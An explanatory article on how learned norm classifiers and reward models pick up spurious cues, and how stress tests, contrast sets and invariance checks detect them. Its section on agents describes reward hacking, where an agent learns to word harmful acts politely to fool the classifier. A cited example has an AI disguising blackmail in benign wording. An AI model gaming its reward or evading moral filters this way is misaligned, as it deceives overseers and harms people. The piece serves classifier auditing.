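# Detecting spurious cues in learned norm classifiers with stress tests and interpretability

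## What norm classifiers are and how they learn the wrong cue

A norm classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an action, or a piece of text, and scores how acceptable it is. It learns from examples that people have already judged. Norm classifiers include models of everyday moral judgement, toxicity filters, and classifiers that catch harmful requests to a chatbot. Reward models, which learn from human preferences and produce scores used to train another model, also count when they score conduct. Developers mainly use a norm classifier's score to block whatever falls below a threshold or to help train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent receives the score as part of its reward and learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded.

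A norm classifier can give the right answers for the wrong reason. If the acceptable examples in its training data share an irrelevant property, such as courteous wording, the model may have learned to detect courtesy. Its accuracy will look excellent until the model is given a courteous description of something harmful. Auditors look for such cues before deployment with stress tests, which alter the inputs and check how the score changes, and with interpretability methods, which examine how the model produces the score.

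### Two norm classifiers

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used the children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* to train an early norm classifier on top of BERT and XLNet, two pretrained language models. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves improperly, so the strip is already labelled. The classifier takes a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" and outputs two numbers, L_norm and L_¬norm, which give its confidence that the behaviour is normative or non-normative, respectively. It reached up to 90% accuracy on the strip and, without further training, 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

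Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, connected this classifier to agents playing three small text games. Crowd workers had written three longer descriptions of each action an agent could take. The game picked one at random, and the classifier scored it. The simplest agent received the game's reward multiplied by L_norm. A second received the reward multiplied by (L_norm − L_¬norm), so a non-normative classification could turn a reward into a penalty. A third received the unmodified reward but multiplied its preference for each action by that same difference before choosing.

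In a game about a superhero and a bank robbery, the shortest route to success involves beating an informant and shooting the robber. An agent without the classifier learned that route, while the two agents with a modified reward almost always took the longer, peaceful one. But the result depended on phrasing. When Al Nahian and colleagues used one set of paraphrased descriptions at a time, the classifier mislabelled some actions in one of the three sets, and the agent's behaviour became a mixture of normative and non-normative acts. Some of the average scores they report are also odd. "Annoy teammates" gets 0.345 for normative and 0.218 for non-normative, while "go south" gets 0.279 and 0.365. These scores suggest that something other than the conduct affected the classifier's output, but they do not identify a cue.

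Delphi is a much larger model of the same general kind, with 11 billion parameters. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave a later account. Its developers took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. About 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations. The annotators were mostly educated, white and American. Delphi takes a short description and returns a yes or no, or a brief verdict, such as "good" for "helping a friend" and "bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

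On unseen items from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, without examples in its prompt, and 79.5% for GPT-4. Those GPT models are now old, so the margin is mostly of historical interest. The 92.8% matters more here because it measures agreement with crowd workers on situations from the same pool as the training data. Other tests of Delphi make small changes to the wording, which gives a different kind of evidence. Agreement is still the usual standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgements of curated scenarios. Researchers have since used Delphi, like the comic-strip classifier, to steer agents in text games.

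### What makes a cue spurious

A property A of the input is a spurious cue for the label Y if it helps to predict Y in the training data but has no bearing on whether the input meets the norm. A helps to predict Y when P(Y = y given A = a) differs from P(Y = y). For example, a classifier given the names in the comic strip could label every sentence by checking for "Gallant".

Most such correlations are weaker and arise while people write or select examples. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model this as annotators rejecting some of the examples they think of. Suppose that a word on its own carries no information about a yes-or-no label, so the probability of "yes" given the word is 0.5. Whenever an annotator thinks of an example that contains the word and has the label "no", they discard it with probability r and think of another. The probability of "yes" given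 the word in the finished dataset is then 1/(2 − r). If annotators discard half of such examples, two-thirds of the remaining examples with the word are labelled "yes".

Gardner and colleagues hold that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a favourable review, because a competent reader takes in the whole sentence. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats different kinds of correlation as the same. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because replacing it with "movie" leaves the correct label positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

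A label can also depend on words that don't predict it individually. If a dataset balances negated and plain sentences carefully enough, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although the label depends on both. So we can't tell from correlations alone which cues are spurious. Eisenstein concludes that any meaningful definition of "spurious" requires knowledge of the task.

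An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. No one has built this classifier. Let h = 1 if an act is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p = 1 if the description is politely worded and 0 if it is not. The classifier computes a score for "acceptable",

score = 0.5 − h + 2p,

and accepts anything above zero. In its training data every harmless act is politely worded and no harmful act is.

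| Act | Score | Verdict | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, polite | 2.5 | accepted | yes |
| Harmful, not polite | −0.5 | rejected | yes |
| Harmless, not polite | 0.5 | accepted | no |
| Harmful, polite | 1.5 | accepted, wrongly | no |

The classifier is 100% accurate on the training data. But it gives politeness twice the weight of harm, so a politely worded harmful act passes and scores higher than a bluntly worded harmless one.

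*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about predicting how well different algorithms will do on a problem, uses a narrower definition. It calls a feature spurious if the feature adds information about the target beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but adds none in deployment. This definition excludes politeness in the invented example, because h already determines the label in training and p adds nothing. The broader definition includes it, which is useful because when two features overlap perfectly, the training data give no basis for preferring the right one.

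### Correlated, encoded, relied upon

Three claims about a cue are easy to confuse. The cue may predict the label in the data, which anyone can check by counting, without a model. The model may encode the cue, meaning that a small classifier, called a probe, can identify the cue from the model's internal activations. And the model may rely on the cue, meaning that its output changes when only the cue changes.

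None of these guarantees the next. If a developer converts all text to lower case before training, the model cannot learn from capital letters, even if they predict the label perfectly. A large language model encodes a sentence's tense, its language and much else, but a classifier built on top may not use most of this information. In the invented example, deleting the last term leaves the score 0.5 − h, which still classifies every training item correctly. Politeness would be just as correlated with the label as before, but the classifier would no longer rely on it. In practice, too, some trained models barely rely on strongly correlated cues, so *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, tests for correlation and reliance separately.

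Reliance on the spurious cue is what matters for deployment, but the standard test misses it. Developers usually measure accuracy on a randomly held-out part of their data, which has the same correlations as the training set. In the invented case, the test set would contain only the first two rows of the table. The formulas 0.5 − h + 2p, 0.5 − h and 2p − 1 would all be 100% accurate on those rows, even though 2p − 1 ignores harm altogether.

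Collecting more data in the same way does not help. In Gardner and colleagues' model, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the biased value 1/(2 − r) but never moves it towards 0.5. Their experiments show that inference classifiers, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, pick up some of this bias. They gave a classifier isolated words and measured the probability it assigned to each class. On one dataset, the probability of a class was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a strong statistical link to that class than for weakly linked words. On a second dataset, with a different classifier, the difference was only 2.2 points.

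Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, describes the same pattern in small language models on sentiment and inference tasks, where shortcuts often give high accuracy on familiar data but fail when the data shift. Even a test on shifted data can mislead if it reports only one average. Models that are more accurate on ordinary test data usually also do better on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks of distribution shift for subsets where the more accurate models do worse, and found some that occasionally made up more than half of the shifted data.

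### Which of two cues a classifier adopts

When two rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one the model learns. Experiments from August 2026 measured which rule models learn in this situation, mostly using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. The experimenters took 37 two-valued features of a text, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and harmful or benign advice. They paired the features and trained classifiers on data in which the two always went together, for instance with Spanish code as one class and English prose as the other. Then they tested the classifiers on the missing combinations. In this example, the fine-tuned model classified Spanish prose and English code by language.

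The size of such a win is the log-odds in favour of the winning feature, averaged over the two missing combinations. From 663 pairs, the experimenters fitted one number per feature, its "strength", so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts the size of the win, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. On pairs not used in the fit, the strengths predicted the right winner 92.4% of the time when the whole model was fine-tuned, and 96.5% when the classifier was a probe on the model's activations. The wins were also nearly transitive. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third in over 98% of cases.

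Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) ranked near the top, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy ranked near the bottom. This is discouraging for norm classifiers, because one meant to detect harm will tend to pick up almost any cue that occurs with harm. A reward model trained on preferences in which quality coincided with style followed the same ranking. Harmfulness competed better in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, but lying and sycophancy gained less.

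The experimenters also tried adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature. This corrected the results on the fourth combination in 69% of cases. It failed when the gap in strength between the features was large, mostly where the intended feature was a safety behaviour such as lying. An instruction naming the intended feature usually shifted the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature but had little effect on the probe.

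These results deserve some caution because the passages were synthetic, AI tools did part of the work from a human's designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The human in charge estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct. Earlier experiments, from 2021, support the general idea. They found that a feature had more influence on a fine-tuned language model when a probe could extract it more easily before fine-tuning and when it accompanied the label more often.

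### What an agent does with the gap

A filter scores whatever people send it, and polite descriptions of harmful acts may be rare among those inputs. An agent rewarded by the score, however, chooses its own inputs by trying actions and repeating those that score well. This moves it away from the situations that people judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score while failing the intended objective, as this kind of distribution shift, because optimisation relies on the score where human preferences constrain it least.

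*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts the point in a formula. Let q be the true acceptability of an output and s a spurious part that the training data happened to reward. The learned reward is

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α, between 0 and 1, says how well the reward tracks what it should. Training pushes r up by whichever term gives way more easily. An appendix works through a two-point case in which optimising r lowers the share of truly acceptable outputs, although r looked predictive in training.

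Under the invented classifier, an agent that begins with a blunt harmful act scores −0.5. It would gain 1 point by giving up the harm and 2 points by rewording the act politely. Suppose that the agent's total reward is this score plus the task reward. Once it has learned to be polite, a harmful act lowers its score by only 1 point, so if the harmful route earns more than 1 extra point on the task, the polite harmful act gives the highest total reward. Ordinary training will then lead the agent to that act, even if no one is looking for the flaw.

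*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning using a reward based on surface features such as citations and legalese. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The researchers had built the flawed reward on purpose, so the experiment is evidence about what happens when a model is optimised for a bad score, but not about how often learned scores are that bad.

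*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports from earlier work on reward models that more optimisation generally widens the gap between the proxy and the true reward. The damage may not show at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes an exact example with five possible outputs and a proxy that favours rare bad ones. True reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 early in optimisation, so a developer who checked then would see an improvement, but true reward falls to 0.40 under stronger optimisation.

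### Spurious by which norm?

Calling a cue spurious assumes a view of what the norm is. Politeness is a spurious cue if the norm is about harm, but it is what the classifier should detect if the norm is about manners, and many of Delphi's verdicts are of the form "it's rude".

Researchers often take a position on what makes a cue spurious, usually without saying so. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or was socially harmful. All four reasons apply to an X-ray classifier that predicted pneumonia from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. For a norm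 classifier, some can apply without the others. The name of an ethnic minority might predict annotators' verdicts in every dataset from a given country because the annotators are judging by it. The cue would then generalise across those datasets and match how humans judge, but a norm classifier still should not use it.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make this kind of argument against Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They point out that anti-Roma views have majority support in parts of Europe, and that a model trained on crowdsourced judgements there could inherit them. Averaging many guesses at an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight, but they argue that moral questions have no independent answer for judgements to converge on. They add that societies revise their norms through argument, which a trained model shuts off. They also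 reject the defence that Delphi only describes what people think, because the answer "it's wrong" is a judgement about what ought to be.

Jiang and colleagues say that they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it. They grant that a model trained only on crowd opinion will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and they propose correcting it with principles imposed from above. This answers part of the criticism, but someone still has to choose the principles. An auditor likewise has to state a norm before sorting the cues Delphi should use from those it should not.

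The Norm Bank's labels mix religious rules, health advice and morality, which makes it harder to tell legitimate reasons from spurious cues. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant, presumably on religious grounds in the first case and medical grounds in the second. Whether "Mormon" and "pregnant" are legitimate reasons or spurious cues depends on which of the three the classifier is supposed to model.

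## Minimal pairs and invariance checks

The most direct test of reliance on a cue is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. In the invented example, adding courteous wording to a harmful act raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts these scores to probabilities of "acceptable" of 0.38 and 0.82. The act is equally harmful in both inputs, so the whole increase comes from the wording.

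A result on a single pair could be a fluke, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Auditors therefore write many pairs for each cue they suspect and collect them in a behavioural test suite. Running the suite requires only the classifier's outputs, so auditors can use it on a commercial classifier whose training data and internals they can't see.

### Building a test suite

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, CheckList, which is adapted from software testing. The paper used it to test sentiment classifiers, duplicate-question detectors and models that answer questions about a passage, but the same steps apply to norm classifiers.

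An auditor begins by listing suspected cues, such as courteous wording, personal names, length and spelling mistakes. The auditor then writes test items for each cue, either from templates or by editing existing texts. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and software fills the slots with every combination of words from prepared lists. For a norm classifier, a template with ten names, twenty acts and five courteous phrases would produce 1,000 sentences. Finally, the auditor records the expected result, runs the classifier and computes a failure rate for each cue.

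CheckList has three types of test, which differ in what the auditor expects:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known labels. A norm classifier should reject "He stole her purse".
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter, such as changing the thief's name, and expects the same verdict as before.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the output a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that the sentiment did not become more positive.

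Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same classifier, so they also work on texts that nobody has labelled.

To put the invariance failure rate in a formula, let x₁ to xₙ be the original texts and x₁′ to xₙ′ the same texts after the edit. Let v(x) be the classifier's verdict and P(x) the probability behind it. Under CheckList's rule,

failure rate = (1/n) × the number of texts for which v(xᵢ′) ≠ v(xᵢ) and |P(xᵢ′) − P(xᵢ)| > 0.1.

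The margin of 0.1 stops a text on the threshold from counting as a failure when its probability barely moves. But the rule can also hide reliance on a spurious cue. In the invented example, removing the courtesy from a description of a harmless act lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.62. The act is still accepted, so the item passes. A suite of only harmless acts would give a failure rate of zero for a classifier that weighs politeness twice as heavily as harm. If the score is used to reward an agent, a fall of that size matters even when no verdict flips, so the average change in score is worth reporting too.

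The models tested in 2019 and 2020 are now outdated, but the results show the kinds of failure a test suite can find. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in airline tweets, Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed on 20.8% of them and Amazon's on 14.8%. When they added a random web address or Twitter handle, Amazon's failed on 24.8%. BERT, trained on film reviews, was 91.5% accurate on the held-out reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of test sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

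Some tests were precise enough to show which cue the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the men's and women's names, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed. The grammar is the same throughout, so the errors must come from an association between the sex of the name and the job.

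### Contrast sets and functional tests

A classifier that accepts everything passes every invariance test, so a suite also needs small edits that should change the verdict. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the people who build a dataset should write such edits for items in its test set. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits should be small so that any accidental regularities in the original remain while the correct label changes. This is the opposite of an adversarial example, where an attacker changes the input so that the model's answer changes but the correct label does not.

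A classifier gets credit for a contrast set only if it labels every member correctly:

contrast consistency = (number of sets with every member correct) / (number of sets).

The invented example shows what these tests add to ordinary accuracy, which can't separate the three scoring formulas given earlier. Suppose half the held-out items are polite and harmless and half are blunt and harmful. The invariance test adds courtesy to the blunt items and removes it from the polite ones. The contrast sets keep the tone and change whether the act is harmful.

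| Scoring formula | Held-out accuracy | Invariance failure rate | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − h (harm only) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 − h + 2p (both) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2p − 1 (politeness only) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten language datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the contrast set, and consistency was 77.8%. Consistency was lowest on a task about the timing and frequency of events. The next lowest was 17.3%, for a grammatical parser that had to decide which earlier word a phrase belongs to. The parser almost always kept its first choice, regardless of how the phrase was worded.

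Edited items might be harder or badly written, so the researchers also took the tests themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On one reading-comprehension dataset their score fell by 6.8 points, so harder or badly written items may explain a little of the models' drop there. Most edits took only one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours.

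*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies similar ideas to hate speech classifiers, which are norm classifiers in the sense used here. It has 29 functional tests, each a group of short posts that share a correct label and target one ability. Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities from earlier research and interviews with civil-society organisations, and annotators checked the posts. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) explains the method with the pair "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A classifier that flags every post containing the word "hate" gets the second one wrong.

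The non-hateful posts are the useful ones for finding spurious cues, because they share vocabulary with hateful posts. Several tests use counter-speech, in which someone quotes or refers to a hateful remark to condemn it. A filter that relies on offensive words will block the person objecting. Röttger and colleagues found serious weaknesses in research models and in two commercial ones. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages but had to drop the tests on reclaimed slurs and on slurs with a second, innocent meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. A cue list written for one language therefore can't simply be translated into another.

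### What passing a test implies

A failed invariance test is fairly easy to interpret, provided that the edit changed only the cue. A pass is harder. Veitch and colleagues supplied a theory of it in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Let Z be the cue, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z and nothing else had intervened. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

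f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A minimal pair is one example of X(z) and X(z′). Invariance is defined over every text, but a suite tests only the pairs that someone wrote. If n randomly chosen pairs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 pairs. This bound applies only to texts of the kind in the suite. An agent that trains on the classifier's score may well find the remaining failures, or produce other kinds of text that the suite doesn't cover.

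Veitch and colleagues also derive consequences of invariance that researchers can measure in ordinary data, without writing pairs. Developers can train a classifier with a penalty for violating those consequences, which makes it at least partly invariant. But a penalty that suits data with one causal structure may do badly on data with another.

In the invented example, the formula 0.5 − h ignores politeness, yet it gives polite texts in the training data a higher average score than blunt ones because all the polite acts are harmless. An auditor who required equal averages would therefore reject an invariant classifier. Comparing only texts with the same label would avoid that mistake in principle, but no two texts in this dataset share a label and differ in politeness, so testing for invariance requires newly written pairs.

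### Tests of moral judgement

*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) applied these methods to a classifier of everyday moral judgement. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, trained on the Moral Stories dataset. Each story, written by a crowd worker, has a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence, and the classifier labels the action moral or immoral. The dataset's creators reported 99.8% accuracy for their own model, and Fitzgerald's copy reached 99.55%.

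He then edited the first 333 rows of the dataset in four ways. The first kind of edit changed a fact in the story, usually in three to five words, so that the correct label reversed. The other three kinds described the same action in loaded language, replaced the norm, or swapped the characters' genders or names, and were not supposed to change the label.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Stories | Accuracy |
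|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Fact changed (all kinds) | yes | 188 | 51.6% |
| Fact changed (object only) | yes | 23 | 26.1% |
| Loaded wording, direct | no | 227 | 77.1% |
| Loaded wording, indirect | no | 101 | 59.4% |
| Misleading norm | no | 180 | 98.3% |
| Genders swapped | no | 164 | 100% |
| Names swapped | no | 158 | 100% |

(Fitzgerald's abstract gives 98.8% for misleading norms, but his results table has 98.3%.)

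The table shows two different failures. In the first, the classifier ignores a change that should reverse its verdict. This probably explains the 51.6% accuracy better than guessing does. The classifier gets almost every unedited story right and each edit reverses the label, so an error usually means that the verdict didn't change. It therefore missed the new fact in about half of the stories, and in about three-quarters of those where only an object changed. An auditor can infer that the verdict rests on words the edit left alone, but can't tell which ones.

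The second failure is reacting to wording that doesn't change the act being judged. "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space" still describes a shooting, so the first three words should not affect the classifier's output. Across 227 edits that stated a moral verdict outright, accuracy fell by about 22 points. Here the edit does identify the cue, which is the stated verdict. Fitzgerald finds this partly encouraging because it suggests that the classifier's labels are related to the meaning of "moral". But he also points out that an AI system could exploit it, for example by describing the blackmail of a politician as helping him to "re-orient his policy objectives".

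These numbers depend on edits that Fitzgerald wrote and labelled himself, and he reports no test of whether other people would agree with his labels. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, and Fitzgerald acknowledges that he isn't one of them. Some labels are debatable. In one story, a man breaks a norm by calling an ambulance for a minor cut. The edit makes the nail that cut him rusty, and Fitzgerald changes the label to "moral". Many people would say that the man needs a tetanus jab but not an ambulance. Another printed example comes from the set where every label should reverse, but the action is still labelled "moral" after the edit.

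The main result holds despite this. Even if a fifth of the 188 labels were wrong and all of those errors had counted against the classifier, it would still have misjudged about 28% of the stories, compared with under 1% before the edits. The figures for small groups, such as the 23 object edits, are much less reliable.

The result for indirect loaded wording is also weaker than it looks. In one story, Murray puts out a hand for a cat to sniff, and in the edited version he does so "threateningly", which is arguably a different act. Fitzgerald concedes that such wording can imply a different situation. The 59.4% therefore reflects both reliance on tone and some reasonable changes in output. The 77.1% for direct statements is the better measure of reliance on a spurious cue.

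Even with no errors in 158 name swaps, the failure rate could be as high as about 2%, and that assumes the stories were a random sample. Fitzgerald counts the 98.3% result for misleading norms as a success because the classifier sticks to its verdict. That is right if the norm is only background, but if a developer supplies the norm to tell the classifier which standard to apply, the same result means that the classifier ignores the instruction.

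Moral Stories reports that a classifier was 84% accurate when it saw only the action and 99% accurate when it also saw the norm, the context and the consequences. An agent choosing what to do next can't supply the consequences, so near-perfect accuracy was never a realistic baseline for that use.

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi, the crowd-trained model described earlier, questionnaires that psychologists use on people, to find out which moral principles it had picked up. Its answers resembled the views of the young, liberal and educated Americans who probably supplied most of its labels. Because Delphi was sensitive to phrasing, the researchers wrote up to ten versions of each statement and averaged the answers.

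The variation lost in averaging is useful for finding spurious cues. Delphi inconsistently rejected both the claim that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong. Across ten phrasings, it fully supported the idea that following scripture makes an action right, but scored only 3.5 out of 10 on the same idea about religious tradition. It also classified 11 of 16 breaches of mere convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated these breaches 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

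These answers are good evidence that wording affects Delphi's verdicts, but they don't show which cue is responsible, because the questionnaires change several things at once. To identify the cue, someone would have to follow up each contradiction with controlled pairs.

Such tests have become fairly common for language models. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, of which 45 considered how the wording of a scenario affects the answer and 28 measured consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions. They describe the consistency results as discouraging.

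### Reward models and image classifiers

Reward models add a complication because they return a score with no natural threshold. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *reWordBench* by testing rankings. Each item in their benchmark has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They transformed the items in 28 ways that should leave the order of the two responses unchanged. For instance, quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher.

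Some transformations use fixed templates, some imitate natural noise such as typing errors and paraphrase, and some target code, mathematics or safety. The most telling one targets mathematics. In the original benchmark, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading marked "Answer". Wu and colleagues suspected that reward models had learned the format, so they swapped the two formats. Ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Correct solutions scored lower and wrong ones scored higher, as one would expect if the models relied on format.

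The researchers tested ten leading reward models from December 2024 and found brittleness in both small and large ones. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own. One had a standard training objective, while the other had an added penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ. With s as the human score and r as the model's, the penalised model minimises the average of

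(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. This is a direct way to train for invariance.

| Type of item | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | Penalised: original | Penalised: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

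The penalty reduced the accuracy lost to transformations in every row, even for transformations that have little to do with paraphrase. The safety row is the closest to a norm classifier, since it tests whether the model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate. In that row, the penalised model lost fewer points than the standard one but was less accurate both before and after the transformations, so invariance alone is not enough to judge a classifier. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training data with no explicit safety examples.

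Safety was also the only row in which the standard model lost more points to paraphrase than to the other transformations (11.8 versus 9.1). However, a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a few by hand, so part of the loss could come from paraphrases that softened or sharpened a request.

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built 1,510 pairs of images in which one image breaks a written safety policy and the other does not. They started from unsafe images and used an editing model to remove only what made each one unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. They then gave the policy to eight models that process both images and text, and asked them to judge each image separately. The best model was right on 73.0% of the images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 63.1% and recognised only 39.2% of the unsafe ones.

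By far the most common error was to call both images in a pair safe, which is again a failure to respond to the detail that matters. Accuracy on the pairs was only 0.2 to 5 points lower than on ordinary images from the same source, so the models had most of this weakness on ordinary images too. The pairs help explain the errors, though. In one model, errors were more frequent when the image encoder gave the two images in a pair similar representations, which suggests that the crucial detail was sometimes lost before the model applied the policy.

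### Limits of written tests

A test suite covers only the cues that someone thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a duplicate-question classifier. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those given a list of linguistic abilities to consider found 5.5, and those given templates as well found 6.2. Even a Microsoft team that had tested its sentiment classifier extensively found many new bugs in a session of about five hours. A good checklist therefore helps a lot, but it covers only cues that its writers already knew. Swapping answer formats in reWordBench, for example, worked because somebody had already noticed the pattern in the data. Gardner and colleagues accordingly say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can show that a model is wrong near a test item but can't confirm that it is right.

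Edits can also change more than the cue. SafetyPairs gives a rare count of how often this happens. An automatic check of which details had changed and which had stayed the same rejected 72% of the image edits. The researchers then rejected 23% of the rest by eye, leaving about a fifth of all attempts usable. Text edits can have the same problem, though they look easier, because courtesy can alter an act as well as its description. "Would you mind leaving?" may be a request where "Get out" is an order. If an auditor uses that pair to test for reliance on politeness, a change in the score is weak evidence because the act may have changed too.

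Moral disagreement causes a separate difficulty. Snoswell and colleagues argue that above a certain level of complexity, reasonable people disagree about most moral problems, and that combining their verdicts can produce an inconsistent set of judgements. This is a serious problem for contrast sets, which need a correct label for every member. It affects invariance tests less, because two people may disagree about whether a lie was justified and still agree that the liar's name should make no difference. But they do have to agree that the changed detail is irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Some would say that a person's age or occupation affects what they ought to do, in which case a changed verdict is not a failure.

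Snoswell and colleagues' most far-reaching objection is to ready-made scenarios. Whoever writes "He took the money from his sick mother's purse" has already picked out the facts that matter. In their view, this completes 99% of the task for the model and tests it only on the last 1%. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and had them extract the morally relevant details. They recommend testing on unfiltered records of what AI agents see, reason and do, without first isolating the moment when something important happens.

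The objection applies more to some conclusions than others. If courteous wording flips the verdict on a one-sentence scenario, the classifier relies on courtesy in that case, however artificial the sentence. A filter for short messages may also receive inputs much like the test items. But a classifier that passes on tidy sentences may still fail on a long log, where the harmful step takes up one line and many more irrelevant details could influence the verdict. Auditors can make test items more like real inputs by editing real logs, but they must then check much longer texts for unintended changes.

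## Finding cues nobody listed and confirming them by editing the text

Hand-written edits test only the cues that somebody suspected. To find other cues, researchers have either had a language model propose them and then checked each one on the classifier, or searched for inputs that the classifier misjudges and worked out the reasons later.

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava released *UNMASK*, which proposes cues and checks them. They applied it to inference, sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but only the toxicity classifiers are norm classifiers.

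### From a proposal to a confirmed cue

GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. The code might check whether a text contains "never", "no" or "not". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't. On the inference data, this produced 625 suggestions, and removing faulty code and near-duplicates left 172.

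The next stage finds the cues that go with a label, using the odds ratio to measure how strongly. Suppose that a texts with the cue have the label and b do not, while c texts without the cue have the label and d do not. Then

odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d).

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If 80 of 100 texts containing "please" are labelled acceptable, the odds are 4 to 1. If 50 of 100 texts without it are labelled acceptable, the odds are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4.

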